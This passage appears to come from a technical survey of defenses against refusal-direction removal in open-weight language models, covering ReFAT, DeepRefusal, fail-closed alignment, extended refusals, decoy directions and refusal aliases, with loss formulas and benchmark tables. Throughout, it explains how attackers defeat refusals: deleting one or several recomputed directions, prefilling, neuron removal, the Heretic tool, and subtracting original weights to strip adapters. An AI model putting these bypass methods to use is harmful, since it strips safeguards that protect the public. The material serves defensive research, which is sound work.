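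ReFAT trains on harmful requests paired with refusals and on harmless requests paired with helpful answers. About half the time, it removes the refusal direction while the model processes the harmful requests. The loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize) is

L = −½ E[log p(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)] − ½ E[log p(refusal | harmful request)] − E[log p(answer | harmless request)]

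where p is the probability that the model gives to the desired text and E is an average over examples. The direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT computes it again every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

After this training, deleting the refusal direction was much less effective. The attack success rate fell from 53.3% to 10.4% in Llama 3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B, and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B. Training on the same examples without removing the direction lowered the rate less, to 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2% respectively. In Yu and colleagues' sample answers, the trained Llama model opened in a playful or friendly tone when the direction was missing, but then refused. The defense failed more often when a prompt led the model to answer in another language or in slang, perhaps because Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from standard English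 requests.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, took a similar approach with DeepRefusal. They computed one direction before training and used it throughout. At each step, they selected each layer with probability ½, then each token within a selected layer with probability ½, and removed the direction there, so a given token in a given layer lost it a quarter of the time. They also trained the model to switch to refusing after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. This protects against prefilling, an attack that supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

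To test the result, Xie and colleagues computed a new refusal direction on each trained model and deleted it. The success rate of this attack was 0.2% in Llama 3 8B, down from 92.5% before the training, and zero in Gemma 7B, down from 78.9%. In Llama 2 7B it fell only from 90.4% to 36.9%. Deleting the original model's direction from the trained Llama 2 had no effect, so its refusals no longer depended on that direction, but more than a third of them depended on the new one.

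Removing the direction more often strengthened Xie and colleagues' defense but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. In one series of tests on Llama 3 8B, with a removal probability of 0.3, the attack succeeded 73.5% of the time and the model refused 23.5% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions. At 0.5 the figures were 3.3% and 28.5%, and at 1 they were zero and 49.5%.

### Outside tests of ReFAT and DeepRefusal

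Both defenses have looked weaker when other researchers tested them. Xie and colleagues tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and found the resulting directions unstable. An attack that deleted a new direction from that version of Llama 3 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, ran a larger test at J.P. Morgan. They trained eight models with ReFAT and with several other defenses, then attacked them mainly by editing the weights. In Qwen2.5 7B, deleting the difference-in-means direction produced an average harm score of 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. But deleting several directions produced a score of 0.60 with ReFAT and 0.20 without it. On a combined measure of safety, answer quality and capability, five of the eight models did worse with ReFAT than with no defense.

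Brugere and colleagues argue that training against one estimate of the refusal direction protects mainly against attacks that use that estimate, because an attacker can compute another from different prompts, layers or tokens. The trained Llama 2 model's behavior fits this explanation. But Brugere and colleagues were promoting a rival defense, and they ran ReFAT at its default settings. ReFAT has no official code, and another research team left it out of a comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its published results. Some of the failure may therefore come from the reimplementation.

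That benchmark did not include DeepRefusal. *Addition by Subtraction* tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained with it. The model withstood direction deletion well but refused 48% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous, compared with 5% for the original model.

### How fail-closed alignment works

Engineers call a safety system fail-closed if a fault makes it deny access, and fail-open if a fault lets everything through. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes ordinary refusal training as fail-open, since losing one direction is enough to make the model comply. The goal is a model that still refuses after losing several directions.

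The invented model A from earlier is fail-open, because it needs both of its signals of strength 3 to pass a threshold of 4. Lowering the threshold to 2 would make either signal enough, but the model would also refuse some harmless requests. A question about how to kill a computer process might produce two signals of 1.5, for a total of 3, so the model would answer it with the original threshold and refuse it with the lower one. A better fix is to keep the threshold at 4 and raise both signals to 5 on harmful requests only.

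How a developer trains these signals also matters. For example, a model might start with two signals of 3 and a threshold of 4. The developer removes the first signal and trains until the second reaches 5, then restores the first, removes the second, and trains until the first reaches 5. The model now survives the loss of either signal, so more rounds like these add no protection, but an attacker who removes both leaves a total of zero. If the second round removes both signals instead, the model can refuse only by developing a third.

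Coalson and Hong's method removes the signals cumulatively in this way. Each round has four steps:

1. Find a direction that causes refusal when added and prevents it when deleted.
2. Combine it with the directions from all earlier rounds into one operation that removes them together.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while this operation is active.
4. During the same training, keep its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

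For the first step, they use the gradient search that Wollschläger and colleagues developed, and accept only directions linearly independent of the earlier directions. The new direction doesn't have to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so it may overlap with them considerably.

This overlap complicates the second step. Let r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and take an activation h = (5, 2, 1). Its components along the two directions are 5 and 4.6. Subtracting 5r₁ and 4.6r₂ from h gives (−2.76, −1.68, 1), which still has a component of −2.76 along r₁, because the two subtractions removed the overlap twice. Coalson and Hong avoid this by first finding perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as r₁, …, rₖ. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix Qₖ, the operation is

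Pₖ(h) = h − QₖQₖᵀh

In the example, the columns of Q₂ are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so P₂(h) = (0, 0, 1), which has no component along either direction. During training, the method applies Pₖ at every layer and every token of harmful examples.

The third step minimizes the negative log-probability of a refusal y to a harmful request x, with all k directions removed:

L_safe = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; Pₖ)

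The sum runs over the tokens of the refusal. For harmless requests, the directions stay in place, and the training minimizes

L_util = Σₜ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ and p are the original and current models' predictions for the next token, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The full loss is L_safe + λL_util, averaged over the examples. Coalson and Hong set λ to 1. When they set it to 0 for Gemma 2 2B, the model answered only 40.8% of harmless requests.

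They used 5,000 harmful requests, 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 XSTest questions, and in most cases trained each model on its own earlier answers. After ten rounds, they kept the version that resisted prompt attacks best on a small validation set. The training takes little computation by a developer's standards. Each step takes about twice as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning, but each round uses only about 10,000 examples.

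### Removing all ten directions

Coalson and Hong tested for redundancy by removing the directions from Llama 3 8B cumulatively, first r₁, then r₁ and r₂, and so on. With all ten removed, the attack success rate on 200 harmful requests rose from 0% to only 1%. For a comparison version whose training had removed only the newest direction in each round, the rate climbed steadily to 97%.

Counting refusal directions can be misleading. For each version, Coalson and Hong also added each direction separately while the model processed harmless requests. In each version, five directions pushed the share of requests answered below 80%, so the two models look similar by this measure. Only removing the directions together revealed that the second model's refusals depended entirely on its ten directions, while the first model could refuse without any of them.

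The 1% result is limited evidence of security because the method's tenth round trains the model to refuse with exactly these ten directions removed. The test mainly confirms that this training worked on new requests. The comparison model was never trained to refuse with several directions removed. An attacker would look for whatever the model still uses to refuse, which necessarily lies outside the ten.

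The ten directions are also not all working backups. On harmful requests, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with each of the first five directions, compared with 0.03 or less on harmless requests. For the last five, the similarity was about zero on every kind of prompt. Adding a direction was a weak test of whether the model uses it, since a researcher can add a signal that the model hardly ever produces itself. Even so, adding a direction made the model answer fewer than 10% of harmless requests for only three of the ten, and for only two in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

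Since the model still refuses with the first five directions removed and the last five nearly inactive, something else must produce the refusals. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may push refusal into nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions cannot find. This would help a defender, at least against attackers who delete directions. Alternatively, the search may have missed a direction that a better search would find.

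### Deleting a newly found direction

Coalson and Hong also computed two refusal directions for each defended model, one by difference in means and one by gradient search, and deleted each separately. This tests tampering, because deleting a direction at every layer is equivalent to editing the weights. They report the experiment in an appendix, and their main results concern prompt attacks, which need no access to the weights.

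The table's first column averages the results of six prompt attacks on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The second averages the results of deleting the two new directions in four of these models. The last gives the average share of 50 harmless XSTest questions that the five models answered. Continuous adversarial training disturbs the model's token vectors during training, and latent adversarial training disturbs its internal activations. Both use disturbances chosen to encourage harmful answers.

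| Defense | Prompt attacks succeeding | Success after deleting a new direction | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 92.4% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 11.1% | 12.1% | 58.8% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4.5% | 5.5% | 46.4% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 59.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 22.4% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 2.5% | 79.6% |

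Latent adversarial training resisted prompt attacks almost as well as fail-closed alignment, but attacks that deleted a direction succeeded nine times as often against it. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting the difference-in-means direction defeated it 56.5% of the time. Resistance to prompt attacks is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist tampering.

Fail-closed alignment had the lowest average attack success rate in the deletion test, but in Llama 3 8B, deleting the direction found by gradient search succeeded 17% of the time. Removing all ten training directions from the same model had succeeded only 1% of the time, so the new direction probably lies at least partly outside them. If so, the search for training directions was incomplete, whether or not nonlinear mechanisms also exist. Coalson and Hong deleted only one new direction at a time, but an attacker could find several and delete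 them together, as the training does.

A low success rate in the second column may not mean that a model has a useful backup, because a model that refuses almost anything alarming may also keep refusing after losing a direction. Refusal training with harmful openings never deletes a direction, yet in Llama 3 8B it cut the success of difference-in-means deletion from 92% to 2%. Continuous adversarial training cut it to zero. But these two models answered only 26% and 18% of the harmless XSTest questions, respectively. The result for fail-closed alignment is more convincing because Llama 3 8B still answered 92% of those questions after that training, compared with 98% before.

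These tests also leave out stronger edits such as Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which removed refusal from Gemma 4 31B in Young's experiments when difference-in-means removal had failed. Brugere and colleagues benchmarked several kinds of weight edit but did not include fail-closed alignment. These experiments do not test fail-closed alignment against fine-tuning either, and Xie and colleagues explicitly excluded fine-tuning from their work on DeepRefusal.

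### Redundancy among neurons

Training against the loss of directions also made the models harder to attack through their neurons. Coalson and Hong used a method from Wei and colleagues to find neurons that mattered for safety but not for ordinary tasks, then switched off different numbers of them in four models. In three of the undefended models, the attack could succeed at least 85% of the time while lowering accuracy on general benchmarks by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, attacks that succeeded this often lowered accuracy by about 19%. On the trained Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded only 78% of the time, even when it lowered accuracy by nearly 25%.

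These success rates are less certain than those in the table because in this test Coalson and Hong checked only how each answer began, and a damaged model's answers may often have been useless.

*Addition by Subtraction* describes the reverse experiment, in which the training removes neurons and the attacker removes a direction. The method ranks the neurons most important for refusal. It switches them off in stages, starting with the most important, and trains the model to prefer refusals while they are off. At the end it switches them all back on, so the model has both its original safety neurons and whatever it developed to replace them.

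The table shows each trained model's scores after attackers searched it again. Scores range from 0 to 1 and depend on how specific and convincing the harmful answers were, so a useless answer scores at or near 0.

| Model | Direction deleted: before training | Direction deleted: after training | Neurons removed: before training | Neurons removed: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
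| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The neuron attack in the last two columns differs from the one that guided the training. The low scores after direction deletion suggest that the replacement neurons mostly do not depend on the old refusal direction, though Llama 3.2 3B remained fairly easy to attack either way. The method caused few unnecessary refusals. The trained Llama 3 8B refused 1% of the XSTest evaluation questions and Gemma 2 2B refused 4%, although the training had included other XSTest questions.

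### Prompt attacks and prefilling

Against prompt-based attacks, fail-closed alignment outperforms latent adversarial training by 0.44 percentage points, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.051 after correction for multiple comparisons). The 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.89 points in its favor. Its lead over the other three defenses is statistically significant.

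The results of fail-closed alignment also varied between models. On Gemma 2 9B, an attack that reverses the word order of a request still succeeded 21.5% of the time against it, while latent adversarial training stopped the attack completely. On Granite 4.1 8B, a more recent model, attacks succeeded less often on average against DeepRefusal (0.7%) than against fail-closed alignment (1.9%). But the DeepRefusal version answered only 38% of the XSTest questions, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

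Coalson and Hong measured how far prompt attacks suppressed each direction in the trained Llama 3 8B. Three of the attacks reduced the activity of the first five directions by 10% to 58%. A prompt can only influence these directions through the model's own processing of the text, which explains part of the defense's success. However, someone who has the weights can set the activity of any direction they find to exactly zero.

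Attackers can also use prefilling, which requires no change to the weights. Fail-closed training lowered prefilling's average success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate remained between 83.5% and 87.5% in Llama 3 8B, the model that kept refusing with ten directions removed. In Xie and colleagues' tests, DeepRefusal cut prefilling's success rate from 86.8% in the original Llama 3 8B to 0.4%, probably because its training included harmful openings. A developer could combine the two methods, but redundancy among directions is not enough alone if the model stops refusing once an answer has begun.

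Coalson and Hong studied only models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. They caution that models trained to reason may have different refusal mechanisms, so the method may need changes to work on them.

### Could the redundancy itself be compact?

Coalson and Hong mostly trained all the weights, but their method also works with low-rank adapters. With adapters of rank 128 on all the linear layers of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, average success against the four attacks they tested was within about 0.6 percentage points of full training, and the models answered more harmless requests. They trained Qwen2.5 14B only with adapters. Yu and colleagues used adapters of rank 64 or 128 for ReFAT, and Xie and colleagues needed only rank 16 for DeepRefusal.

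A matrix with 4,096 rows and at least as many columns can have rank up to 4,096. An adapter of rank 128 has about 3% of that maximum, and one of rank 16 has about 0.4%. So a defense that spreads refusal over many directions in the activations may still come from a low-rank change to the weights.

An attacker who has the original model can undo this defense. The defended matrix is W + BA, so subtracting W isolates the adapter's contribution, BA. Removing BA restores the undefended model, whose refusals the attacker can then disable by deleting one direction. The original models in these experiments are already public, so an attacker could skip the subtraction and use them directly. The defense makes sense only if a developer releases the defended version and keeps the original private.

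An attacker without the original weights has a harder problem, because they cannot tell which part of the summed weights came from the adapter. Youssef and colleagues' method for reversing ROME edits may not help, since an adapter trained for refusal does not necessarily dominate the largest components of the matrix.

But the attacker doesn't have to recover the adapter exactly. Wei and colleagues isolated Llama 2's refusal-specific ranks without comparing the model to an earlier version. They removed roughly one hundred ranks per matrix, which is close to the size of these adapters. If adapter training puts all the backup mechanisms into ranks that do little else, the same method might remove them together with little damage to the model. If the backups rely heavily on the original weights, removing them should cause more damage.

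Coalson and Hong's results do not distinguish between these possibilities. They left the adapter-trained Qwen model out of the direction-deletion test, and their neuron-removal test did not target ranks. A useful experiment would be to train Llama 3 8B once with an adapter and once with all its weights, remove the refusal-specific ranks from each, and compare how much capability the attacker has to give up.

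## Varying how refusals are worded

Fail-closed alignment builds backup refusals by deleting directions during training, searching for directions again in every round. A simpler approach would change only the training data. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If this repetition is why refusal depends heavily on one direction, a developer could make refusal harder to remove by varying how refusals begin or what they contain.

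### How a repeated opening could produce one direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined this explanation in the chat version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. The argument starts with a single training step. To choose the first token of an answer, the model compares the last layer's activation h with a vector wₖ for each token k in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities pₖ. If the training example is a refusal that begins with token r, the loss is −log pᵣ, and its gradient with respect to h is

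g = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …) − wᵣ

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation h toward wᵣ and away from a weighted average of the vectors for the tokens the model currently expects. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes h toward the same vector for every harmful request, whether the request is about malware or fraud. Beginning refusals with 16 different words spreads these pushes across 16 different vectors.

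This formula covers only the last layer, while the most effective refusal directions in OLMo came from layers 7 to 10. Training also changes activations only indirectly, by changing the weights. Labunets therefore measured the effect directly, by taking one tiny training step on the first token of a single answer, recording how the activations changed, and restoring the weights before the next example. Across seven sets of prompts, the main axis of these changes at layer 7 had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in 2,048 dimensions. First-token training seems to explain part of the refusal direction, but roughly two-thirds of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.56² ≈ 0.69) lies outside that axis.

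Training on refusals moved activations toward refusal, while training on either compliant answers or random English words moved them away from it. The random-word result is harder to interpret because random words are not compliance. The axis may partly encode whether the answer will begin with a typical refusal word.

The derivation also applies only to supervised training on written refusals. In OLMo's released checkpoints, a working refusal direction had appeared by the end of that stage, but deleting it removed substantially more refusals in checkpoints from later stages, starting with direct preference optimization. Repeated openings may therefore help create the direction, but they may not explain why the finished model depends on it so much.

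### Stable rank

To measure how spread out refusal is, Labunets took the activation for each harmful request, subtracted the average activation for harmless requests, and stacked the results as the rows of a matrix M. The average of these rows is the difference in means. The ordinary rank of M would be a poor measure, because it counts even a tiny variation as a full dimension. Stable rank takes the size of each dimension into account:

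stable rank = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The squared Frobenius norm of the matrix M, ‖M‖_F², is the sum of the squares of its entries. It also equals the sum of the squares of the singular values σᵢ, which are the sizes of M's rank-one components. The spectral norm, ‖M‖₂, is the largest singular value, σ₁.

A matrix with singular values (3, 1, 1) has a stable rank of (9 + 1 + 1)/9, or about 1.22. One with singular values (2, 2, 2) has a stable rank of 12/4 = 3. Both have an ordinary rank of 3, but removing the largest component reduces the sum of squared singular values by 82% for the first matrix and only a third for the second.

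A model can have a high stable rank without redundancy. The invented model A had two equally strong refusal signals but still complied after losing either one. Stable rank also doesn't measure how strongly a layer controls refusal, as Labunets cautions.

Stable rank can also measure how much the refusals in a training set vary in their openings. Each refusal becomes a row in a matrix, with a 1 in the column for its first token and zeros elsewhere. The stable rank of this matrix is 1 divided by the share of refusals that have the most common first token. If 60 of 80 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/60, or about 1.33, however varied the other 20 are. If the 80 refusals are split evenly among 16 first tokens, it is 16. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset where most begin the same way therefore barely raises the stable rank.

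### Training with more varied openings

In OLMo, the stable rank of the activations for 60 harmful requests was only about 1 to 3. Labunets first tested, without retraining the model, whether variety in refusal wording was linked to the effect of tampering. The test used groups of 80 harmful requests, and each group's refusals in a public dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings. Groups with more varied openings had a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers, and deleting the refusal direction removed slightly fewer of the model's refusals to them. But the weights were the same for every group, so the difference must come from the requests. Requests with more varied refusals may cover more varied topics.

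Another experiment avoided this problem by keeping 80 requests fixed and pairing them at random with refusals that used 1 to 16 different openings. The stable rank of the gradients still rose with the number of openings. It was about 2.3 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, so the added variety reached the layers where refusal directions work best.

Labunets then trained five versions of OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, each equally often. Labunets compared the versions at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Those with more openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when the direction was deleted. Labunets also repeated the attack throughout training on the versions with 8 and 16 openings. Deleting the direction lowered their refusal rates by at most 55 and 37.5 percentage points, respectively.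 That difference is seven questions out of 40 and could be chance, so the trend across all five versions is better evidence.

Labunets warns that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defense on their own. The attack had one advantage, since it computed the direction from the same questions it was tested on, but it deleted only that direction. If varied openings spread refusal over several directions, an attacker can try deleting several with very little extra effort.

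### Refusals that explain first

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the whole refusal. Each of their extended refusals contains a neutral explanation of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. In their example, the answer to a question about email spoofing for phishing explains what spoofing is, declines to provide techniques, and describes the harm phishing causes.

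They had GPT-4o write extended refusals to about 4,300 harmful requests, averaging 111 words, and added about 5,700 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. They fine-tuned three chat models on these 10,000 examples. They attacked each model by deleting a difference-in-means direction. They chose the direction whose deletion reduced refusals the most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged the answers to 550 harmful questions.

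| Model and training | Refusal score before deletion | Refusal score after deletion | MMLU before deletion | MMLU after deletion | Coherent answers after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary | 100% | 20.7% | 47.5% | 46.8% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, extended | 100% | 92.7% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended | 100% | 90.9% | 65.0% | 64.5% | 98.7% |
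| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ordinary | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended | 100% | 96.7% | 59.6% | 54.4% | 96.2% |

The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Attacking the extended Llama 2 and the smaller Qwen model lowered their scores by about another 5 points each, which is what a defender would want. The attack lowered the larger Qwen model's score by only 0.5 points.

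The training also changed the length of ordinary answers. The median answer to a general instruction fell from 126 words to 55 in Llama 2 but rose from 177 to about 364 in the smaller Qwen model. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, a common side effect of other defenses.

The extended models also resisted some other attacks better. The success rate of one set of adversarial prompts fell from 93.8% to 41.0% in Qwen2.5 3B, but only from 17.8% to 14.0% in Llama 2. After more than 1,400 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, the extended Qwen2.5 3B still refused over 90% of harmful requests, while the ordinary model's refusal rate had dropped substantially. But the ordinary models had received no additional safety training, so the improvements may not come from the wording.

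### Did the refusal signal spread?

Abu Shairah and colleagues believe that extended refusals spread the refusal signal across many dimensions. To see which part of the refusal mattered, they trained three more versions of Qwen2.5 3B, each on one part. After deletion, the version trained only on reasons had a refusal score of 86.2%, the one trained only on explanations 81.1%, and the one trained only on short refusals 17.8%. The last version serves as a control, showing that more training on ordinary refusals does not protect the model.

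These results fit the hypothesis about repeated openings. Short refusals begin similarly, while explanations and reasons often begin with the topic, such as "Email spoofing". But nobody measured the stable rank of these models, and at least one of the scores has a simpler explanation.

The version trained only on explanations had no explicit refusals in its additional training, yet it got a "refusal score" of 81.1%, probably because the judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe. A neutral overview of email spoofing counts as safe even if the model never declines the request. After deletion, this version may have continued to give overviews of sensitive topics, as it had learned to do, and the same behavior could account for much of the full version's score. Llama Guard 3 gave similar results, scoring the three attacked models at 89.3% to 94.6%, but it also labels answers only as safe or unsafe.

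This distinction matters for the claim about redundancy, because a habit of giving overviews could depend on its own single direction, which a different edit might remove just as easily. It may not matter much for safety, since an attacker who wants instructions gets little from an encyclopedia-style paragraph.

Brugere and colleagues show that a single safety score can be misleading. In their tests, latent adversarial training gave Llama 3.2 1B a harm score of only 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests. Incoherent answers can also count as safe, but in the extended-refusal result they account for at most about 11 points of the attacked Llama 2's 72-point advantage over the ordinary model.

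Longer refusals could also make the attacker's estimate of the direction less accurate. The attack measures activations at the end of the prompt, where an ordinary model is about to write "I'm sorry" if the request is harmful and a normal answer if it is harmless. An extended-refusal model is about to start explaining something in both cases, and explicitly refuses only later. A single direction might still control that later refusal, but the difference in means at the end of the prompt could miss it. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried many layers and several positions, all before the answer. Computing the direction from activations just before the refusal sentence would test this possibility directly.

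Their geometric evidence has the same weakness. They measured the distance between the average final activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Deletion shrank this distance by about 29 to 34 units in the ordinary models and by 8 to 14 in the extended ones. The smaller reduction would occur if refusal had spread out, but also if the attacker had deleted the wrong direction. The remaining distance also doesn't reliably predict refusal. After deletion, the averages were still about 83 units apart in the ordinary Llama 2, which mostly complied, but only about 61 apart in the extended version, which mostly didn't. However, distances in two differently trained models may not be on the same scale.

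Young describes other ways a model can resist deletion without spreading refusal over more directions. Later layers may partly compensate for the edit, or the prompts used to estimate the direction may contaminate the estimate. In one previous study, adversarial safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model moved refusal to an earlier layer, where it still occupied only a few dimensions.

Young later repeated the original extended-refusal results without retesting them. Brugere and colleagues noted that the method had been tested only against attacks based on the difference in means, but they left it out of their own benchmark. The evidence therefore still comes from one team and three models of at most 7 billion parameters, and that team is unsure whether the defense works in larger models. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation would be an especially useful test, because it could work even if extended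 refusals make the refusal direction hard to find.

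## Hiding the refusal direction or planting false ones

Extended refusals may work partly by making the refusal direction harder to estimate. Several defenses from 2026 aim for this effect directly, by changing the weights so that the usual calculation gives the attacker a wrong or useless direction. They aren't meant to give the model a backup way to refuse.

Hiding the refusal direction or planting false ones is concealment. Unlike redundancy, it fails once an attacker finds and deletes the right direction. The invented model B has two refusal directions, so it keeps refusing after it loses one, even if the attacker knows exactly where both are. But concealment can take very little effort, because the developer doesn't have to teach the model a new way to refuse.

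### Decoy directions

A difference in means picks up anything that consistently separates the attacker's two lists of requests. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) take advantage of this by adding a large difference that has nothing to do with refusal. They rewrite a few neurons that have little influence on the residual stream, only one per edited layer in the simplest version. Each rewritten neuron measures the component a of its input along the refusal direction r, then writes

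s · g(a) · u, where g(a) = βa² / (1 + e^(−βa))

Here u is a decoy direction perpendicular to r, and s and β are positive constants. With β = 1, g(3) is about 8.6 and g(−3) is about 0.4. Harmful requests therefore produce a large signal along u, and harmless ones produce very little.

For example, let r = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). Suppose harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (3, 0) before the defense. If the decoy adds 9 along u, the harmful average becomes (3, 9). The attacker's estimate is then (0.32, 0.95), which points mostly along the decoy.

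To choose u, Muhamed and colleagues simulate the attack and adjust the decoys until deleting the estimated direction changes the model's predictions as little as possible. They also penalize lost refusals and changes to harmless answers, and they keep the rest of the model fixed. One run takes about two minutes on a data-center GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defenses they tested. However, they tried 30 configurations for each of their main models. When they used random perpendicular decoys in Llama 3 8B instead of optimized ones, deletion still succeeded 72.3% of the time.

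### A bound on the overlap

An attacker may delete k directions instead of one. Let C be a matrix whose columns are the differences between harmful and harmless activations that the attacker measures, and suppose the attacker deletes its k strongest directions. Muhamed and colleagues split C into a decoy part and a remainder, and prove that

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σₖ − ρ)

The overlap is the largest cosine similarity between any direction in the space the attacker deletes and any direction that controls refusal. Here σₖ is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy component, ρ is the strength of the remainder, and ρ_R is the strength of the refusal signal within that remainder. The bound holds only if the decoys are exactly perpendicular to refusal and σₖ is greater than ρ. Under these conditions, if the decoys are much stronger than everything else that separates the two lists, the attacker's directions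 are nearly perpendicular to refusal.

In the example, σ₁ is 9 and both ρ and ρ_R are 3, so the overlap is at most 3/(9 − 3) = 0.5, and its actual value is 0.32. Protecting against more deletions is harder because splitting a fixed total decoy strength B equally among k components gives each a strength of only B/√k. With B = 9 and four decoys, each has a strength of 4.5 and the bound becomes 3/(4.5 − 3) = 2, which is uninformative because an overlap can never exceed 1.

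A small overlap also doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Deleting (0.32, 0.95) from a plain refusal signal of (3, 0) leaves (2.7, −0.9), so 90% of the refusal component remains. But deleting it from (3, 9), where the refusal signal and the decoy occur together, leaves nothing. The defense therefore seems to depend on refusal signals that appear without the decoy, perhaps because later layers add them after the attacker's edit has removed the decoy. This would fit the study's finding that, in models where only a few layers control refusal, decoys work best at or before those layers.

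### Decoys against standard and adaptive attackers

Muhamed and colleagues tested their defense on Llama 3 8B against three attacks. The standard attack deletes a difference-in-means direction at each layer. The second attack uses Heretic, a free tool that automatically searches for a good weight edit, with 200 attempts. The third attack is adaptive. It deletes a direction, recomputes the difference in means with that deletion in place, deletes both directions, and continues for up to eight rounds.

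The table shows attack success rates, using the most successful round for the adaptive attacker. Answer quality is the model's score in that round on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10. Circuit breakers and representation bending both train a model to distort its internal representations of harmful requests.

| Defense | Standard deletion | Heretic | Adaptive attack | Answer quality after adaptive attack | XSTest questions answered |
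|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 73% | 7.5 | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 3.5 | 60.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 7.1 | 95.6% |
| Representation bending | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 6.6 | 98.4% |
| Decoys, simplest version | 1.8% | 18.0% | not tested | not tested | 91.6% |
| Decoys, eight varied groups | 0.1% | 22.7% | 65% | 6.2 | 94.0% |

The adaptive success rates come from one automatic judge and the others are averages over three, so the two are not strictly comparable. The eight-group version uses neurons that respond to slightly different directions, which is meant to help it hold up better when an attacker deletes several.

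Decoys almost completely stopped the standard attack, and its success rate also stayed below 10% in five other model families. Collecting more data did not help the attacker, because the decoy shifts the average and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted average. The success rate ranged from 6% to 12% with between 32 and 1,024 requests in each list.

Recomputing the direction helped the attacker. This adaptive attack had a 65% success rate against the decoys, compared with 58% against representation bending, the best of the trained defenses. Deleting 32 directions at once from the simplest decoy version raised the success rate to 79%, about the same as for the undefended model in that test. The test did not measure answer quality.

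ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed, had a quality score of 7.4 before the attack but only 2.5 after the first deletion. This drop is good for a defender, who wants a model that works normally until someone tampers with it. Muhamed and colleagues treat it as a weakness, since low attack success may only mean that the model is broken. ReFAT's real weaknesses in this study are that it refused many harmless questions and that Heretic still succeeded 85.3% of the time.

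All of these results assume that the attacker has only the defended weights and does not fine-tune them. Someone with the original weights could ignore the decoys, and fail-closed training has the same limitation. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could add decoys to models before redistributing them, but this would help only if the unprotected versions were not available elsewhere.

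### Bait and aliases

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a related method in which one adapter adds a false signal to the activations an attacker measures, and another adapter in the next layer cancels it, so the rest of the model receives nearly normal activations. Across four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, the defense raised the lowest refusal rate that Heretic reached from an average of 16.25% to 71.75%, counting only edits that barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. The attacker used Heretic's default estimate of the direction, so the result does not show how well the defense would work against someone who adapted to it.

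Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal direction with random vectors, or aliases. In the simplest case, the edit changes a matrix W that writes to the residual stream into

W̃ = W + (a − r)rᵀW

where r is the refusal direction and a is its alias. Whatever W would have written along r now appears along a. Truong then corrects the matrices that read from the stream, so that later layers respond to the alias much as they responded to the original signal. The method requires no training.

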